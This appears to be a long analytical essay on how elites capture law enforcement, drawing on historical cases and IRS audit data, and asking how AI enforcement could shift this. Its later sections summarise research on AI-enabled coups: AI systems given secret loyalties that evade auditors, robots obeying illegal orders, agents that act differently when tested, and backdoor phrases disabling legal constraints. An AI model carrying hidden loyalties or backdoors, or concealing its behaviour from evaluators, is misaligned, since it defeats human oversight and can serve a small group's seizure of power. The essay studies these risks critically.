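In February 1929, officers employed by the Pittsburgh Coal Company arrested a miner named John Barkoski, who died after more than four hours in their barracks. In *Coal and Iron Justice*, an article for *The Nation*, Butler (1929) reported on the trial of three of the officers. A company doctor testified that he had watched their lieutenant beat Barkoski with a strap and twist his broken nose. A former company policeman said the lieutenant had hit Barkoski with a poker until it bent, then straightened it and continued. The defence claimed that Barkoski had stabbed an officer and was injured in the struggle that followed. The jury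 acquitted all three men, and the judge said he had never been more surprised in his life.

While the case was pending, the legislature passed two reform bills. The stronger one would have confined the officers to company property, except when guarding payrolls, and required them to bring every prisoner before a magistrate. Governor John Fisher signed the weaker one, which renamed the force the Industrial Police and required three citizens to endorse each candidate, but those citizens could be company officials. Butler blamed quiet lobbying by the coal operators and other industrial interests.

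The system ended in 1931, when a new governor, Gifford Pinchot, withdrew the companies' commissions. Governors had held the power to do this since 1866, so he did not need a new law. His predecessor, Fisher, had revoked thousands of individual commissions without dismantling the force.

### Ten dollars or five

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave the officials who judged slaveholders' claims a financial incentive to rule for the slaveholders. Federal courts appointed commissioners, who had previously done mostly administrative work, to decide whether an alleged fugitive should be sent back to slavery. A commissioner received $10 if he ruled for the slaveholder and $5 if he released the prisoner, according to an annotated text of the Act from Dickinson College. The slaveholder paid the fee either way. Supporters defended the higher fee by saying that sending somebody back involved more paperwork,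 but Senator John Hale of New Hampshire called the commissioners "ten dollar judges".

The Act favoured slaveholders in other ways besides the fee. It barred alleged fugitives from testifying. A federal marshal who refused to carry out a warrant faced a $1,000 fine, and if a prisoner escaped, the marshal could owe the slaveholder the full value of that person's labour. *Ten Dollar Judges* (Lee, 2023) traces the commissioners' new duties to those of Southern justices of the peace, who had long handled runaways. The Southern senators who drafted the law were in effect extending their local system of enforcement to the North.

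Wingert (2023), in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, counted 135 people whose cases came before federal authorities under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Officials sent 107 of them, or 79%, into slavery. An older count of 191 people had put the rate at 82%, but it included some cases twice and others that were not federal.

These figures do not show how much the extra $5 mattered. The ban on testimony would have produced a high rate by itself, and slaveholders may have pursued only the cases they expected to win. Commissioners paid the same fees also behaved very differently. Four of them sent back half of all the people returned. In Indianapolis, by contrast, William Sullivan gave John Freeman's lawyers nine weeks to prepare, over the slaveholder's furious objections, and then released Freeman.

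Wingert argues that most commissioners were part-time officials with political ambitions, who cared more about their neighbours' opinions than about the slaveholders'. Many people refused the job. Samuel Carpenter, a commissioner in Cincinnati, thought the Act unconstitutional and said he would resign rather than issue a warrant. In Pennsylvania, a Supreme Court justice complained that threats had driven some commissioners to stop enforcing it. These refusals made the law harder to use, but they left the work to more willing men, such as Richard McAllister of Harrisburg, who appointed his own deputies and asked alleged fugitives leading questions over their lawyers' objections.

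Overall, the resistance was effective. Historians estimate that 1,000 to 3,000 people escaped from slavery each year, so the 135 federal cases over the decade amount to roughly 1% of escapes. A contested hearing could cost a slaveholder nearly as much as the market value of the person he was claiming, or more, and most slaveholders decided not to pursue a claim. Congress repealed the Act in 1864, during the Civil War.

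### When lawsuits stop working

In the Gilded Age, the decades of rapid industrial growth after the Civil War, Americans relied heavily on private lawsuits to hold businesses to account. Big companies could hire better lawyers than their opponents, drag out a case or corrupt the judge. In 1868, rival financiers fighting over the Erie Railroad obtained contradictory orders from different New York judges. One of the judges, George Barnard, owed his position to the city's Democratic party machine and changed sides during the dispute. The state removed him from office in 1872.

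The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003) that Americans set up agencies between 1887 and 1917 to regulate railways, food, medicines and competition partly because large firms had become too good at subverting litigation.

Their model concerns a firm that is deciding whether to pay for a safety precaution. A court makes the firm pay only after an accident. Since accidents are rare, the damages have to be large to make the precaution worth buying. If it costs c and lowers the chance of an accident from p to q, the damages D must satisfy

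(p − q)D ≥ c

An inspector can fine a firm for skipping a safety precaution even if nobody gets hurt. Because inspectors can impose these fines more often than accidents happen, a smaller fine is enough to deter the firm. But the firm can also pay to subvert the court or the inspector, and it will do so whenever that costs less than the penalty. Large, rare penalties therefore give it more reason to corrupt the process than small, frequent ones.

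Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs $10,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. Damages must be at least $10,000 ÷ 0.02 = $500,000 to persuade the firm to buy it. An inspector who checks the firm in half of all years could achieve the same result with a fine of $20,000. The best system then depends on what it costs to subvert justice:

- At $600,000, lawsuits work, and the state can save the expense of inspections.
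- At $100,000, the firm would rather corrupt the court than pay damages, but it would still obey the inspector.
- At $5,000, it would corrupt either of them, so the state might as well do nothing.

On this account, industrialisation moved many firms from the first situation to the second because the harm they could do grew faster than the cost of influencing a judge.

The model assumes that corrupting an inspector costs at least as much as corrupting a judge, which may be too generous to inspectors. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He reasoned that the public wanted supervision and that the commission's was almost entirely nominal. Glaeser and Shleifer's historical evidence is mostly narrative, and they do not measure how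 many cases firms subverted. Some rules that favoured companies had nothing to do with bribery. Judges generally refused to make employers pay for injuries that one worker caused another, and many of them probably believed in the rule.

### Mercy as a source of power

*Property, Authority and the Criminal Law* (1975), an essay by the historian Douglas Hay, offers an explanation for why people in eighteenth-century England respected the law despite such unequal enforcement. Parliament raised the number of capital offences from about 50 in 1688 to more than 200 by 1820, mostly to protect property. Yet about half of the people condemned to death in the eighteenth century were not hanged, usually because they were pardoned or transported to the colonies.

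Hay thought this combination of terror and mercy suited the landed gentry. Victims had to bring most prosecutions themselves, so a landowner could forgive a poacher or a thieving servant. If the case went ahead, a gentleman's word about the prisoner's character could influence the judge, and his connections could help win a pardon. Poor people who might one day need such a favour had good reason to defer to the gentry. The gentry didn't need to conspire, since every pardon could look like an act of private kindness.

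The system also needed occasional proof that it was impartial. In 1760 the state hanged an earl, Lord Ferrers, for murdering his steward, and the story spread widely as evidence that the law spared nobody. A single execution cannot show that earls and labourers were equally likely to be punished, but on Hay's account it helped people to overlook the difference.

E. P. Thompson, who co-edited the book containing Hay's essay, gave the law more credit. His *Whigs and Hunters*, published the same year, is a study of the Black Act of 1723, which created about 50 capital offences to suppress poachers and protesters in royal forests and private parks. Thompson considered the Act brutal class legislation. But he ended the book by calling the rule of law "an unqualified human good" and arguing against fellow Marxists who dismissed it as a mask for class power. He wrote that an obviously partial law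 will "mask nothing, legitimize nothing", so the law must sometimes be just in order to seem just. Rulers who justified their power by law had to follow its procedures, and they sometimes lost in court.

Hay and Thompson agreed more than this suggests, since Hay also thought the law's displays of impartiality had to be partly real. They differed over how much this restrained the powerful. The fugitive slave hearings give Thompson some support. In Chicago in 1851, a slaveholder's affidavit described Moses Johnson as copper-coloured and about five feet eight inches tall. The man in the hearing room was black and more than four inches shorter, so the commissioner released him. Slaveholders had designed the statute for their own benefit, but it still required proof of identity, and a lawyer could use that requirement against them. *Unwin v. Clarke* counts against Thompson's view, because the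 higher court's strict reading of the statute overrode the magistrates' leniency.

Other historians questioned whether the gentry controlled mercy. John Langbein argued in *Albion's Fatal Flaws* (1983) that many prosecutors were ordinary people and that decisions to spare offenders mostly reflected the seriousness of the crime and the offender's character. Peter King, who studied Essex, found that middling and poor people made many of the important choices, as victims, witnesses and jurors. If they are right, an elite could not have monopolised discretion as easily as Hay supposed, because so many people shared it.

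### What capture depended on

| Enforcers | Who paid them | Who appointed them | Who chose the cases or gave the orders | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrates in Master and Servant cases | Mostly nobody | Lord Chancellor | Employers brought the cases | Lord Chancellor |
| Coal and Iron Police | Coal companies | Governor, from the companies' candidates | Company officials gave the orders | Governor or company |
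| Fugitive slave commissioners | Slaveholders, by the case | Federal courts | Slaveholders brought the claims | Federal courts |
| New York judges around 1870 | The public, plus any bribes | Voters, usually from party nominations | Litigants brought the cases | State legislature |

Money was the most visible means of control, but other means were sometimes more important. The magistrates mostly served without pay and still enforced a law that favoured employers, because many of them belonged to the same class as the employers. Choosing who was appointed could achieve the same result as bribery, and it was legal.

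Outsiders could have removed the enforcers in all four cases. A governor could have ended company policing in any year after 1866, but none did for 65 years. Captured enforcement lasted partly because the people who could have stopped it were indifferent, sympathetic or under pressure from the same elite.

Choosing which cases to prosecute gave elites an advantage that was harder to remove. An employer could wait until labour was scarce before prosecuting, and a landowner could forgive one thief and pursue another. Even if the magistrate then treated everyone fairly, the overall pattern would still serve the person who had decided whom to prosecute.

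Elites' main weakness was that they also needed many other people to cooperate. Commissioners resigned or granted long adjournments, local police sympathised with strikers, and a company doctor described in open court what he had seen in the barracks. Such people did not always change the result, as the Barkoski verdict shows, but they made abuses harder to commit and to hide. Elites usually tried to replace them. Coal companies that distrusted the local police hired their own, and Congress let commissioners appoint deputies in case the marshals were reluctant. But the replacements could also stop cooperating, and a former company policeman testified against the lieutenant in the Barkoski case.

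## What does the theory predict when machines do the enforcing?

The coal companies depended on policemen who could change sides. If software detected offences and issued penalties, fewer people would be in a position to do that. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not discuss AI, but their model can help work out what might follow. Applying it to machines is an inference that requires guesses about how AI would change each part of the model.

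| Part of the model | What AI might change | Exposure (ρ) the elite would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity, g | Detection and punishment become cheaper | Lower |
| Value of extra ordinary effort | Machines do more of the work | Lower, if total output holds up |
| Elite's share of the population, α | Fewer people control production and enforcement | Lower |
| Political weight of ordinary people | Protest loses force, or voters demand equal coverage | Lower or higher |
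| Visibility of what elites do | Software finds hidden offences | Possibly higher |

### Cheaper punishment

AI could raise coercive capacity in several ways. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) points to cameras that monitor an area around the clock without lapses in attention, and to police robots that often withstand gunfire better than officers do. These make it easier to catch people and harder for them to resist. Tokson also cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. A decline in protest would weaken one of the limits on g.

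Proposition 5 implies that elites will accept less exposure if g rises. Ordinary people may not object at first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show in Proposition 2 that if the elite is above the law and small enough, ordinary people's welfare can rise with g up to a point and then fall. Moderate threats stop people from free-riding on one another, but severe ones force them to work more than the results are worth. So if the public sees crime fall after cameras are installed, it could support a system that also gives elites more reason to exempt themselves.

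This prediction assumes that AI strengthens the state more than it strengthens the people the state might punish. Cheap AI lawyers or privacy tools might shift the balance the other way, as iron weapons did in Athens. Legal limits would also keep g down. Tokson suggests that courts could let police search AI-processed video only after someone reports a crime, and that courts or legislators could restrict such searches to serious offences. Tokson's aim is to prevent authoritarian rule, but in the model a cap on coercion also makes elites more willing to accept equal law.

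Better detection also increases the number of cases officials could bring. Tokson warns that pervasive surveillance could give police grounds to arrest nearly everybody in an area for something minor, such as jaywalking. Police would then already have an offence on file for nearly anyone they picked, whereas the prosecutor Jackson described had to search for one after picking the person. Unless penalties also became automatic, officials would still have to choose whom to pursue.

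### When ordinary work is worth less

In the model, elites submit to the law partly because their own effort leads everyone else to put in more effort. If AI can do the work, that extra effort is worth less to them. Automation could therefore make elites less willing to accept equal law, but the model does not imply that it must.

People in the model also work because they fear losing the benefits of cooperation. If ordinary labour becomes less productive and nothing replaces it, everyone has less to lose, including the elite. In the earlier numerical example with g = 0.1, halving the benefits of ordinary work raises the exposure the elite chooses from 0.42 to 0.78, because it needs more punishment to keep its own members working. But if AI output restores the total benefit to its old level, and anyone who stops cooperating loses access to that output too, elites have enough to lose without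 legal punishment and choose no exposure at all. This agrees with Proposition 8, which implies that exposure falls or stays the same when extra effort achieves less but total output is maintained.

The prediction therefore depends on whether anyone can cut elites off from the machines. If owners keep the output whatever other people do, it gives nobody a reason to behave differently, and exposure in the example goes back to 0.78. But a much smaller elite, such as 5% of the population, would choose no exposure in any of these cases, and even fewer people may end up controlling AI.

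*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from history. States have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Meiji Japan fits this account, since its reformers wanted conscripts. A government that could meet a foreign threat with autonomous weapons would have less reason to offer its people such benefits. The paper compares such a government with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can use it to keep social elites and the army loyal.

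Everyday enforcement might still improve. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that automated government could bring lower crime, less low-level corruption and more efficient public services. A driver who now has to bribe a traffic officer might be treated the same as every other driver. But the people in charge of the system could also become harder to hold to account, which would widen the inequality between citizens and their rulers.

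Oil states are an imperfect guide, however. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It wrongly claims that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries have spent oil money on extensive public services while giving citizens little control over the government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

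A tax on AI could pay for services too, but it would not make the state depend on its citizens again. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people who live on redistributed AI wealth depend on the state, which gives the state leverage over them. The Norwegian case suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state stops depending on its citizens, if those institutions are already in place.

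### Orders that nobody refuses

Tokson argues that human enforcers may hesitate where an automated force would do as its commander ordered, and uses an incident in South Korea as an example. In 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. An automated force would also need fewer people to run it, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

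Automation could protect a secret by reducing the number of people involved, even if the remaining administrators were no more loyal than the officers they replaced. Suppose each participant in an unlawful operation independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 87% with 100 participants (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but about 6% with three. These figures are invented, and real officers influence one another, so their decisions would not be independent.

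Subordinates also have to worry about their own legal liability. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), a law review article, argues that this restrains governments that are themselves hard to sue. In its example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged. In a US state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner cannot sue the state but can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the law does not treat the AI as a person and the staff who withheld the medicine did not know the note was false. In the model's terms, exposure has fallen even though nobody changed the law or granted an exemption.

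Human refusal has a mixed record, though. Some commissioners resisted the Fugitive Slave Act, but officials can also decline to act against the powerful, as Pennsylvania's governors long did with the company police. Software has no career to protect, so it might open an investigation into a minister when a detective afraid for his job would not. The case for relying on people who can refuse is strongest when the unlawful orders come from the top, but the same reasoning favors automation when an independent body gives the orders and officials who are timid or friendly to the powerful would block them.

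### Control by a few people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation, considers how one person or a small group could seize a state without needing human supporters. It concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and it describes three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** In one scenario, a military deploys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which takes priority. In some situations they obey illegal orders.
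- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which passes it on until a compromised system reaches the army. Outside auditors with weaker AI fail to find it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack military equipment.

Someone plotting a coup would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The report relies mainly on scenarios. It cites experiments in which AI models hid their goals until they could act on them, but it judged in 2025 that nobody could easily build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without being noticed.

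An elite could benefit from this kind of control without staging a coup. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects that AI agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. The companies that build them could direct them to ignore certain laws for business reasons, and authoritarian governments could use them against dissidents. Legislatures, courts and agencies may also rely on the same few models, so a bias in one could affect how a state writes, interprets and enforces its laws.

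### Why automation might favour equality

In the model, elites commit in advance to accepting punishment, but a real minister can call a friendly official to avoid it. Automation might make that commitment harder to break quietly. If software applies a published rule to everyone, someone would have to change the code, the data or the result to exempt the minister, and that change can leave a record.

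This works only if the system keeps reliable logs and outsiders can read them. Otherwise, automation could hide favouritism instead. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine AI agents at the US tax authority that pick the government's opponents for audits and leave no record of a conscious decision that the victims could challenge in court.

Elites may also want an impartial enforcer to protect them from one another. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards against coups while they do not know who would be on the losing side of one. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to seize power.

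Rivals who make such a bargain need to know that the other side's machines will comply with it. The online essay *Law-Following AI 3* gives the example of two leading AI companies considering an agreement to share their profits. Each company will be very reluctant to sign unless the other can show that its AI agents will carry out the deal. Both would therefore gain from agents whose behaviour an outsider could verify.

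This kind of bargain depends on no faction expecting to win outright. A company or ministry with a large lead might prefer to keep control for itself. Even a successful bargain might protect only the people who made it, much like the rule of law for elites that North and colleagues describe.

Cheap detection could also uncover offences that mostly the rich and powerful have the opportunity to commit. Where an elite has been able to hide its conduct, better detection could mean that a law that formally applies to everyone is also enforced against that elite. Kolt suggests that AI agents could identify tax evasion and fraud in government payments.

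For this to happen, somebody has to direct the software at those offences, and the investigators' AI has to keep up with the AI that their targets can afford. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI that is given all the world's financial information and laws and told to maximize legal profit. Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, including some that humans couldn't understand. An elite with such a system could obey every law and still avoid doing what legislators intended.

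Voters might insist that automated enforcement cover everyone. Proposition 7 offers some support for this, since elites accept at least as much exposure when ordinary people's interests carry more weight, but it does not show that voters would ask for equal coverage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Drivers who receive automatic fines might demand leniency for themselves before they demand stricter treatment of ministers.

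Voter pressure also depends on voters keeping some political power. Kolt warns that perfect enforcement could suppress civil disobedience and penalise people who challenge a law before a court hears their case. If automation does make states less dependent on their citizens, voters would have a better chance of winning equal coverage early on.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

If the danger is an enforcer that never refuses, one response is to build law-following AI, meaning AI agents that refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe et al. contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and break the law when that helps the principals. They consider the requirement most urgent in government, where legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent and the threat of prison cannot deter an AI agent as it can an official.

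O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could fund government AI agents only on condition that they follow the law. An agency would have to prove this in a specified test before deploying the agents. The requirement would cover coercive work such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, but might not cover designing leaflets for national parks. The agents would have to obey a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, but perhaps not every minor regulation.

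A simpler safeguard would be to ban governments from using AI agents. O'Keefe et al. are sceptical of a general ban because it would deprive citizens of real benefits, and because a government may need AI to supervise other AI or keep up with foreign competitors.

Models' lack of legal knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle to the proposal. At the 2025 workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues discussed how quickly models had improved at law school exams. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at best a B, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. It is harder to establish that models will reliably follow the law. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that a hidden backdoor could let a user switch off the legal constraints with a secret phrase.

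Even a reliable agent of this kind would not guarantee equal enforcement. Suppose a ruler orders audits of a hundred critics, each lawful on its own. An agent that checks one order at a time might approve them all. To detect the problem, it would need information about who had not been audited, and the law would have to forbid such selective auditing. The agent would also enforce a statute that openly favours the elite, unless a higher law overrode it.

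### Whose reading of the law?

When machines enforce the law, somebody still has to decide what it requires. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. In the United States, the president has some authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether requiring AI agents to follow the law would intrude on that authority, and they think there are good arguments that it would not. But if the president's interpretation did bind the agents, they would refuse only orders the president already accepted were illegal.

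Routine interpretation raises the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should follow the text of a law or its purpose, and how it should treat rules that trade off consumers' interests against companies'. Human officials in different offices may answer these questions differently. Agents that share a single configuration would answer them the same way in every case. This would make interpretation more consistent, but it would give great influence to whoever writes the configuration.

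Defenders of the proposal reply that the law, unlike ethics, at least has established ways to settle disagreements about its meaning. An agent could predict how the courts would rule and act accordingly. For ambiguous crises, O'Keefe et al. quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development, that military systems could stand aside and let the human military respond. That would work only while the human forces were still large enough to affect the outcome.

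Predicting the courts also offers little protection where the courts or the laws favour an elite. An agent that accurately predicted the higher court's ruling in *Unwin v. Clarke* would have had no legal reason to be as lenient with the workman as the local magistrates were.

Kolt sees a further difficulty in using law to restrain AI when AI also helps write the law. A Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American judges use it to research and draft opinions. As this use of AI grows, the people who direct the agents could influence both the rules and their enforcement. O'Keefe et al. cite a textbook argument that human decision-makers must remain part of the legal system, because an interpretation of law is legitimate only if it comes from someone democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. Keeping humans in that role would preserve some accountability,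 but an elite could still try to choose or pressure them.

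## Who is automated enforcement aimed at first?

Governments usually automate law enforcement one part at a time. A camera can catch nearly every speeding driver on a road, but people still have to investigate invoice fraud. Selective automation means automating enforcement of some laws, or against some groups, while leaving the rest to slower human work. It can make enforcement unequal even if the machines are accurate and no official wants to favour anyone.

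### Cheap cases first

Enforcement is easy to automate when an offence shows up in a standard record, a computer can check that record against a simple rule, and the agency can impose the penalty without going to court. Unreported wages fit this description. American employers, banks and brokers report what they pay people to the federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its Automated Underreporter programme compares those reports with tax returns, and the IRS may propose a correction by letter if they don't match. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence* page, the agency closed 987,460 of these cases in the 2025 fiscal year, about twice as many as its 497,621 audits. On average, it assessed about $6,000 in additional tax per automated case and proposed about $54,000 per audit.

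Matching of this kind does not single out the poor, because a surgeon with a salary and a brokerage account leaves much the same records as a cashier with a savings account. But a specialist may need months to understand the records of someone who owns businesses through several layers of partnerships. Such owners are more likely than employees to belong to an elite, so automating the easy cases tends to expose the elite less than other people.

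This effect would lower ρ, the measure of elite exposure in the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model. Suppose officials punish 20% of violators among both the elite and ordinary people, with equal penalties, so that ρ is 1. If software then raises the rate for ordinary people to 80%, while human investigators still handle the elite's more complicated offences, ρ falls to 0.25, even though nobody has exempted the elite and its members are just as likely to be punished as before.

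This argument is an inference from costs, and we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in practice. Tax audits are a good source of evidence, because the IRS keeps detailed records of whom it audits and also audits some people at random.

### Race-blind audits with unequal results

The earned income tax credit (EITC) supports low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. Eligibility depends on income and which children live with the taxpayer for more than half the year. In 2014 about 19% of taxpayers claimed it, and the average credit was $2,122.

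Audits of these claims are highly standardised. The IRS conducted 94% of them by mail in 2014. A system called the Dependent Database used rules and risk scores to select about three-quarters of the returns, and no person reviewed its selections. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the IRS held the refund until the audit ended. If the taxpayer does not reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

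Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared how often the IRS audited Black and non-Black taxpayers, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The team included researchers from the IRS, the Treasury and universities. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

The IRS does not record anyone's race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a taxpayer is Black is proportional to

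Pr(B) × Pr(F | B) × Pr(S | B) × Pr(G | B)

where B means that the person is Black, F is the first name, S is the surname and G is the neighbourhood. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 12% of the population is Black. A taxpayer has a first name that is twice as common among Black people as among others and a surname that is three times as common, and lives in a neighbourhood where a Black person is four times as likely to live. The odds of 12 to 88 are multiplied by 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which gives a probability of about 77%.

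The formula treats names and neighbourhoods as unrelated once race is known, which is not quite true. So the researchers checked their predictions against about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Predictions based on neighbourhood alone also gave similar results.

They then estimated the gap in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer in the example as 0.77 of a Black person and 0.23 of a non-Black person. This mixes the two groups, so it understates the gap. The second fits a straight line relating the chance of an audit to the predicted probability of being Black, and compares the two ends of the line. It overstates the gap, because even among people of the same race the IRS more often audited those with higher predicted probabilities. The North Carolina records supported both conclusions, so the true gap should lie between the two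 estimates.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower figure comes from audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers, but this explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants alone, the estimated ratio was still 2.9 to 4.4.

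Deliberate discrimination probably doesn't explain the gap among claimants, since the selection was largely automated and race was not an input. Elzayn and colleagues also found that Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. This held at every level of underreporting, so differences in the amount owed don't fully explain the gap.

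### What the software was looking for

To find out what caused the gap, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They used 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS had selected taxpayers at random and checked nearly every line of their returns. These audits showed roughly how much tax each audited EITC claimant had underreported and why, including in cases the usual software would have missed.

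Some simulations ranked people by how much they had overclaimed in refundable credits. Others ranked them by all the tax they had underreported, whatever the reason. For each measure, the researchers tried both a perfect ranking, which no tax agency could achieve, and a ranking predicted from information the IRS would have had at the time. Every simulation audited the same share of EITC claimants, about 1.45%.

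| How the IRS or the simulation chose returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the goal reversed the gap. The largest credit overclaims usually involved a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and Black taxpayers made this mistake more often. One likely reason is that the rules do not let someone claim an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The largest amounts of total underreporting usually came from hidden business income, and the taxpayers who hid it were disproportionately not Black.

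Some people who claimed the credit had high incomes but hid so much of their income that they appeared poor enough to qualify. Software that looks only for overclaimed credits ranks them too low, because the credit is a small part of what they owe. Choosing that goal therefore favoured better-off evaders over people who had made a mistake about a child.

The goal of finding overclaimed credits explains only part of the gap. A perfect search for them would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap in the table is 1.96. Uneven prediction errors may account for much of the difference. For example, the birth certificates that the IRS uses to check family relationships were more likely to lack information about the father when a Black taxpayer claimed the child.

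These simulations cover only people who claimed the EITC, so they do not show that a different goal would reverse the gap among all taxpayers. Race is also a poor measure of power, since most non-Black taxpayers do not belong to an elite. The study is only indirectly relevant to elites. It shows that a technical decision about which violations to count moved enforcement from one group to another, even though the software was not given taxpayers' race.

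### Letters that partnerships could ignore

Rich Americans often hold businesses through partnerships, which do not pay income tax but pass their profits and losses to their partners. A partner can be another partnership, and large partnerships may have many such layers. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), an audit by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that the number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets more than doubled between the 2011 and 2023 tax years, to 334,686. Over the same period, the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%.

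The IRS has tried using AI to catch up. Specialists identified risky kinds of transaction, and a machine-learning model used these to assess 282,884 partnership returns for 2021. It narrowed them to 1,617 of the largest. Staff picked 150 of those for closer review and then 78 to audit. Related transactions brought the total to 82 audits.

By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of these audits, and 33 had led to no change in the partnership's return. About 47% of partnership audits in general lead to no change. TIGTA calls the results preliminary, and audits that find nothing may well finish sooner. But even if all 43 audits still in progress led to a change, the no-change rate would be 42%, only slightly better than usual. If none of them did, it would be 96%.

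It is hard to say how much of this the model caused, because people made the final selection and carried out the audits. An audit that ends without a change also does not prove the return was correct. The IRS says examiners have trouble detecting sophisticated noncompliance. When they find a problem in a complex partnership, the sums are large, and a study in which the agency took part estimated revenue of $20 for every dollar spent.

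The IRS ran the model only once, so it left out 2,204 partnership returns that arrived after February 2023. The inspector general warned that this gave large partnerships a chance to avoid a layer of review, and the agency agreed to run the model several times a year.

In a separate campaign, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships in October 2023 because their balance sheets did not add up, a fault that software can find easily. It received no reply from 163 of them and judged the replies from another 182 inadequate. It audited none of these 345 partnerships, because it lacked the staff and was running out of time. The agency generally has three years after a partnership files its return to examine it, and usually won't start with less than 12 months left.

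A worker who ignores a letter about an EITC audit generally loses the credit, whereas the partnerships that ignored their letters were not even audited. The legal reason is that the letters to partnerships were not formal audits and did not require a response. The practical reason is that when the IRS is already holding a worker's refund, it can keep the money by doing nothing, but to collect anything from the partnerships it would have had to audit them.

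### Fewer auditors, same software

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the IRS $79.4 billion on top of its normal budget, partly so that it could audit more rich people and large businesses. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an article about an inspector general's report, reports that the number of staff who audit returns or collect unpaid taxes rose from 20,098 in 2023 to 27,217 in 2024. Audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000, while audits of everyone else fell.

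Congress later cancelled most of the money, and the Trump administration cut the workforce. By the end of fiscal year 2025 the IRS had lost more than a quarter of those staff, and by January 2026 only 17,517 remained. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell to about 43,000, still more than in 2023.

It is unclear whether the cuts spared the rich more than others. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27%, compared with 30% for all individual audits. But Taxgirl's counts imply a fall of only 21% for all individuals and about 20% for those at or below $400,000. If those counts are right, high earners benefited most.

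In 2025, the IRS started 3,692 audits of people with incomes of at least $10 million, short of its target of 6,786, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for the 2027 fiscal year. Its target for 2026 is 2,264, about as many as it started in 2021.

| Audits started | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 target | 2027 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with incomes of $10 million or more | 4,326 | 4,052 | 3,692 | 2,264 | 2,486 |
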